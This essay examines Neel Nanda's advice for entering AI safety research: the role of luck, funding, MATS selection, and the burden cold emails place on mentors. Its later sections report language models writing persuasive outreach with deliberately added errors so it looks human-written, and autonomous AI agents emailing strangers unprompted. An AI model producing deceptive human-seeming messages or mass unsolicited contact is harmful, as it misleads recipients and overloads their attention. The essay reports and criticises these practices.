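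Nanda's main example is Josh Engels, whom he persuaded to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team. He admits to being biased, and he gained an employee from Engels's decision. He does think a PhD gives students unusual freedom to develop their own research agenda, which industry often doesn't, and that the field needs more people who can develop one. He cares more about the quality of the supervisor or manager than about the choice between university and industry. Leaving could also be much riskier for a student whose right to live in the country depends on enrolment than it was for Engels.

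### What can one career show?

When 80,000 Hours asked how he had accomplished so much by 26, Nanda said it was "mostly luck". He entered interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and he says people in a fast-growing field can quickly become among its most experienced without being especially good. The pandemic had made his planned master's degree less attractive. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with established researchers, though he was rather annoyed that the adviser kept telling him to do AI safety. He didn't greatly enjoy any of his three internships. Then Chris Olah offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team, and he fell in love with the field.

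Nanda nevertheless thinks people can increase their "luck surface area", the number of ways good opportunities can reach them. They can do this by meeting people, getting involved in many things, and sometimes saying yes, so that others bring them ideas. His month of daily blog posts led to him meeting his partner, and he says it also helped him produce some of the public work that helped build the field. An unedited three-hour video he posted of himself reading a well-known interpretability paper got about 30,000 views.

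These examples show that such outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. Imagine that 200 people took the same gamble in 2020 and each had a 1% chance of leading a major research team five years later. About two would succeed, and interviewers would ask those two for advice. Everything they said could be true, and listeners would still learn almost nothing about the other 198. Nanda's case is a little stronger because he describes how initiative leads to openings, but we can't tell from his career how much of his success came from initiative and how much from timing.

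A newcomer's chances depend on both the number of suitable openings in a field and the share they hear about. Suppose a small, growing field has ten such openings a year. Someone who hears about 30% of them gets three chances. In a more crowded field with two openings, hearing about 60% gives only 1.2. By 2025, interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds, and Wiblin, summarizing his interviews with Nanda, describes it as probably too popular relative to other alignment research. In his guide, Nanda encourages people who want to work on safety to consider more neglected areas, such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. A newcomer who chooses a field the way he did might therefore end up somewhere other than interpretability.

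Hall's other worry about the slogan is that AI safety has scripts that look radical to outsiders but are normal within the community, so people can believe they are being original while doing what everyone around them does. Following Nanda's three stages and then applying to MATS is one such script. It may still be sensible, but many other people are following it too, and they will have similar projects to show.

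Nanda's mentees are a better sample than his own career. Of the 50 or so, 80,000 Hours counts seven doing important work at leading AI companies, and several others in important government or regulatory roles. This shows that the route was still open to others after him. But he chose many of these people from a competitive pool and supervised them for months, so their success doesn't measure what initiative achieves alone.

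Some critics doubt that this kind of encouragement changes behaviour. In *Against the Agency-Maxxing Industrial Complex*, the pseudonymous writer humaninvariant argues that popular posts about agency compare readers with very successful people and give them a brief lift, but most readers then return to their usual habits and feel worse for having failed to change. The main evidence is personal experience, and one commenter objected that people do learn such skills through repeated exposure, even if it takes years. The criticism applies better to the slogan than to Nanda's guide, in which he gives readers an exercise to do that afternoon and tells them when to stop.

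### Who can afford to start?

Nanda's schedule assumes a lot of free time. Someone with a full-time job and ten spare hours a week would need 20 weeks for the 200 hours of basics, then another 8 to 16 weeks for the mini-projects, which take two to four weeks at 40 hours a week. That would be seven or eight months of evenings and weekends before their first sprint. Nanda says it is fine for part-time learners to take longer, and that experienced people can move faster.

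The direct costs are smaller. Nanda recommends spending $20 a month on a good language model, another $20 on a coding tool if possible, and eventually renting a graphics processor. In 2025 he also pointed to free versions of some of these.

Savings and other fallback options make the whole plan less risky. When Nanda took his year out to try AI safety, he had an offer from Jane Street and knew he could stop if he disliked the work. Hall describes nine months in which she didn't know what she was doing professionally, and says she and her husband take turns being the other's "anchor", financially or otherwise. Someone who supports a family alone could risk much more by taking the same step.

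Nanda advises newcomers to apply for funding. He named Open Philanthropy's early-career grants as probably the best he knew of for people changing fields, and he also recommends paid mentoring programmes. One such programme, MATS, offered fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS has since launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

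This money makes full-time research possible for people who could not otherwise afford it, but most of it goes to people who have already shown some promise. Nanda says that evidence that someone can do research is incredibly helpful for finding a mentor. In 2025, he asked applicants to his MATS stream to do about 12 hours of research, which is much easier to fit around a job than a month of study. But applicants with months of unpaid practice would probably use those 12 hours better.

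## Does unasked outreach overload mentors?

Nanda's advice adds to the email researchers get from strangers, and the researchers newcomers most want to hear from already get more than they can answer. MATS is also his answer to this problem.

### A change of mind about asking

The most detailed case against constant asking comes from someone who used to recommend it. In 2022, a student in the effective altruism movement published a list of seven ways to become more agentic and praised Nanda's explanation of the concept. The first way was to work out what you need and who could help you get it, then ask them. The student also kept a list of rejections and tried to make it as long as possible, reasoning that someone who never gets turned down isn't asking for enough. Asking had worked well for the student, who at sixteen wrote to tens of strangers about work experience and ended up at the Future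 of Humanity Institute.

A few months later, the same student published a correction, acknowledging that some people find it hard to say no. The student had assumed that anyone who didn't want to help would refuse and anyone who didn't want to answer an email would ignore it. When the student asked around, close friends had no complaints, but someone less close admitted struggling to refuse. People who ask a lot rarely find this out, because reluctant agreement looks much like willing agreement.

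The student also came to see senior people's time as a limited resource that the whole community shares. If nobody holds back, the most confident people get most of it. Praising agency makes this worse because it rewards whatever looks bold, such as sending an absurd number of cold emails, even though studying quietly might do more for the person's goals.

The last harm was to the student, who had got worse at solving problems alone. When a bicycle chain came off, the student let a passer-by put it back on and hardly considered doing it alone. The student also rarely debugged anything without help. That would be a serious weakness in a researcher, and Nanda's mini-projects are partly practice at getting unstuck.

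Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coined the term "social agency" in a comment on the first post, had already raised some of these worries. He disliked the message that "the things you need are in other people's gift". He also expected the post to appeal most to people who needed the opposite advice, and to put off many who needed to hear it. Nanda has the same problem because he relies on readers to notice if they already take too much initiative.

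Neither critic wanted everyone to ask less. Cotton-Barratt thought many people ask for fewer favours than would be best for everyone, and the student meant the correction for a minority. One commenter suggested asking senior strangers for help a few times a year, and later said "a few" could mean anywhere from 3 to 30. Nanda could accept most of this, but the disagreement is over how easy it is for people to refuse.

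### What does a refusal cost?

In his 2020 post on social initiative, Nanda accepted that saying no is "emotional labour". He tried to make it easier by adding phrases such as "no worries if you're busy", and sometimes sent an obviously copied and pasted message so that people would agree only if they liked the idea. But he argued that nobody can be busy and important without learning to turn things down, and concluded that being asked is less of a burden for people with higher status.

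By 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers not to write to the most prominent people. This is compatible with his earlier position, which was about the time one refusal takes, because the total also depends on how many requests a person gets. Suppose a junior researcher gets two requests a week and spends five minutes on each apologetic refusal, while a team leader gets 60 and spends 30 seconds on each. The leader refuses each request ten times faster but spends 30 minutes a week on refusals, compared with the junior researcher's ten.

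In 2020 Nanda was a new graduate thinking about one request at a time, but by 2025 he was one of the people newcomers wrote to. Even so, he advises newcomers to avoid famous people mainly because they are less likely to reply, and doesn't say newcomers have a duty to leave them alone. He and Jemima wrote that most busy people can receive and decline a well-written message fairly easily, and are glad to hear from someone they want to meet. They asked senders to try not to waste people's time, but otherwise to send whatever they liked, as long as they were clear about how useful the conversation would be.

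Declining is easy for Nanda partly because he often doesn't reply at all. On his website, he apologises in advance to the people he won't have the capacity to answer. Declining is harder for someone who feels they owe everybody a response. In *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI*, Harzing (2025), an emerita professor of management, describes weeks with half a dozen requests for unpaid lectures, references or help with a paper. She says that even declining politely takes up a good chunk of her time. These are much larger favours than Nanda recommends asking for, but her experience suggests that requests are the greatest burden on the most considerate recipients.

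Nanda's 2020 argument complicates his 2025 advice to contact junior researchers. If people learn to refuse requests as they become more senior, junior researchers are worse at refusing them. Some want the emails, though. In September 2025, Nanda reported that Josh Engels, then new to his team, would happily receive more.

### The sender's sum leaves out the reader

A rational sender writes when *p* × *v* > *e*, where *p* is the chance of a useful reply, *v* is the value of that reply to the sender, and *e* is the effort of writing. This condition doesn't include the reader's time.

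Suppose again that a message takes half an hour to write and a useful reply would save the sender ten hours, but the chance of getting one is now 10%. On average, the sender saves 60 minutes by spending 30, a net gain of 30 minutes. The reader spends one minute on the message and, one time in ten, another 30 minutes helping, which averages four minutes. The message does more good than harm unless the reader's time is worth more than 7.5 times as much as the sender's.

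That condition will usually hold when a newcomer writes to a junior researcher, but it may not when they write to the head of a large team. Seehrich, a community builder who is generally happy to hear from strangers, makes a similar distinction. He thinks it would make little sense for a philosopher as well known as Nick Bostrom to help an unknown school student choose a university minor.

The time outreach takes from mentors also depends on what the sender wants. Twenty messages at a minute each take 20 minutes to read, while twenty half-hour calls take ten hours. Nanda's preference for quick questions therefore removes most of the burden. Mentors can turn down a call, but they can't tell whether a message is worth reading without looking at it, so the minute of reading is harder to avoid.

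One person can take up a lot of other people's time without behaving badly. In *Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer*, an attendee describes starting 93 conversations through the conference app, getting replies to 73% of them, and having about 47 one-on-one meetings. If each lasted half an hour, other attendees gave up more than 23 hours. They had come to the conference to meet people, and the high response rate suggests that they didn't mind. But if everyone there had arranged 47 meetings, each person would also have had to accept about 47 arranged by others, for a total of 94 meetings, or 47 hours of conversation, in one weekend.

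The student who wrote the two posts on agency had noticed in the comments on the first that if everyone in a small community becomes more willing to ask for help, people who get too many requests will start turning more of them down. Each newcomer then has to send more messages to get the same amount of help.

### When writing takes no effort

The half hour it took to write a message used to discourage people from sending ones with less than a 5% chance of success, which protected readers. If a language model cuts the effort to one minute, that threshold falls to about 0.17%. Someone could then send 500 messages with a 0.2% chance each and expect one useful reply. The sender would spend 500 minutes to save 600, while readers would lose more than eight hours in total.

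In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Sloan (2026) infers from his inbox that people with a new project already ask an AI to find 500 writers, bloggers and others to promote it to, then to send each one a personalised email. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, puts personalised cold emails first in a list of 50 examples.

AI also makes personal detail less convincing. A sentence about the recipient's latest paper used to mean that the sender had probably read it. Nanda concedes that this signal is now weaker, but he thinks a link to research that builds on the recipient's work is still fairly hard to produce.

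Zaman (2026), a professor at Boston University, writes in *Bad advice to aspiring students* that he gets nearly identical emails from prospective students in Pakistan and neighbouring countries, all saying that the same paper inspired them. He arranged a video call with one of them, who turned out to know nothing about the paper or the rest of his research.

Clumsy writing no longer proves that a person wrote the message either. For *Sincerity* (Fowlie, 2026), a physicist asked GPT-5.4 to write a message requesting a summer research placement and to say whatever it took to get one. He then asked for a less polished version with some grammatical errors, and the model wrote one. Its only obvious mistake was leaving a blank for the sender's name in both versions, though he had told it not to leave any blanks.

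AI agents write some unasked emails themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, security expert Schneier (2026) published two emails he had received from AI agents. The sender of one said it was an autonomous copy of Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and offered him a finding about identity checks.

In *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email*, Blekhman (2026) says his lab's website asks prospective members to send him an informal email, and that he recruited essentially all of his postdocs that way. He now regularly gets 20 such emails a day, almost all of them AI-generated. Reading them would take 20 minutes at a minute each, but he says he can't bring himself to do it. A sincere newcomer who spent an evening on his papers could lose their chance because their email arrived among the AI-generated ones.

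None of these recipients works in AI safety, and people who are fed up with their email are more likely to write about it. But newcomers to the field have the same tools, and Nanda encourages them to use language models for almost everything else, so safety researchers' inboxes are probably broadly similar.

The change is particularly hard on people writing in a second language. Zaman's colleagues in Pakistan told him that students use AI partly to avoid grammatical errors, and some students said their professors had strongly encouraged it. He thinks this advice harms other students at the same institutions by biasing recipients against them. Harzing, who isn't a native English speaker either, would much rather read an imperfect email that someone wrote themselves. A newcomer can't know whether a particular reader agrees, but the many complaints about AI-written messages suggest that a few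 mistakes are now less risky than using AI.

Sloan still considers cold emails "totally fine" if they are either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. Nanda's messages from 2020 would pass that test as sincerely impersonal, since he was open about copying and pasting them.

### Do mentors want to be contacted?

Mentors disagree about this, partly because an email can affect selection in some places but not others. In *How to Email a Professor and Actually Get a Response*, a computer science professor who gets hundreds of emails from students describes deleting those that copy an abstract or rely heavily on ChatGPT, or sending a stock reply. The professor welcomes genuine emails as the start of a professional relationship and thinks looking at one or two recent papers is enough preparation. But the professor says most professors wait until all the applications are in before choosing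 whom to interview, because choosing earlier would be unfair to students who hadn't emailed.

A commenter on that post went further and told students not to email at all, because emails would not affect how the commenter viewed their applications. In Blekhman's lab, by contrast, emailing was the first step in applying. A newcomer can often tell whether a researcher wants such emails by reading their website first.

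The usual complaint at conferences is that requests are vague. *Tips for asking people for things* gives an attendee's first-hand account of receiving many meeting invitations with only a vague topic or no message at all, though the app may have been partly to blame. Nobody can decline such a request quickly and be confident that the decision was right.

### An application instead of an email

Nanda answers requests for mentorship by telling people to apply to his MATS stream. He told 80,000 Hours he had sent that reply too often. Applicants choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and send him a write-up. They can spend another two hours on a summary.

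About 32 of them enter a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week research sprint, done full-time in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects go on to 12 weeks of in-person research. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same numbers of places for the summer 2026 round and a deadline of 23 December 2025.

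This lets Nanda concentrate his time on a few people. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs take six hours a week, or 72 hours over the research phase.

Applying to Nanda's stream is also fairer than emailing him in some ways. He advises people who email him to begin with their most impressive achievements, but he judges applicants mainly on a piece of research. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight mentees had little previous experience of interpretability. His four most recent cohorts at that point included seven undergraduates, two financial traders, and nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning.

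The work shifts from the reader to the applicant. A newcomer could write 24 careful emails in 12 hours. If 400 people applied, to take an invented number, they would spend at least 4,800 hours in total, and 368 of them would not get a place even in the online phase.

Nanda says he designed the task to be useful whatever the result, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to decide to pursue research. The evidence is better for those who reach the online phase. The median participant rated it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the 2025 cohort, five people who got no further found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers. MATS also lists a stream run by Arthur Conmy, a former mentee who now works for Nanda. Conmy interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take.

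According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied to the whole programme for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, or 5.5% of applicants. Nanda runs his selection separately, so the odds in his stream may be different.

Selection is also imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standardised coding test helped predict who got in, but was almost unrelated to their later ratings. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so the ratings can't show how well MATS distinguished them from other applicants. Still, the results suggest that rejected applicants should be slow to conclude they lack ability. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, so personal connections matter here too.

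Application systems can be overloaded, just as inboxes can. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. MATS has responded by barring applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, according to its *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027. MATS used a language model to grade the first stage of its summer 2026 round. Nanda's stream had no such ban in 2025, and his 12-hour task is less of a deterrent if an agent can do much of the work.

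A selection process doesn't increase the number of mentors. The summer 2026 MATS programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and 2,200 people applied, or 22 per mentor. Meeting each of the 22 for an hour a week would take more than half of a mentor's working week. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to expand capacity.

Short conversations are much less scarce if newcomers spread their requests across mentors. If each of the 2,200 newcomers had one half-hour call, and the calls were split evenly among the 100 mentors, each mentor would spend 11 hours on calls. If half of the newcomers called only the ten best-known mentors, those ten would spend 55 hours each, while the other 90 would spend about six hours each.
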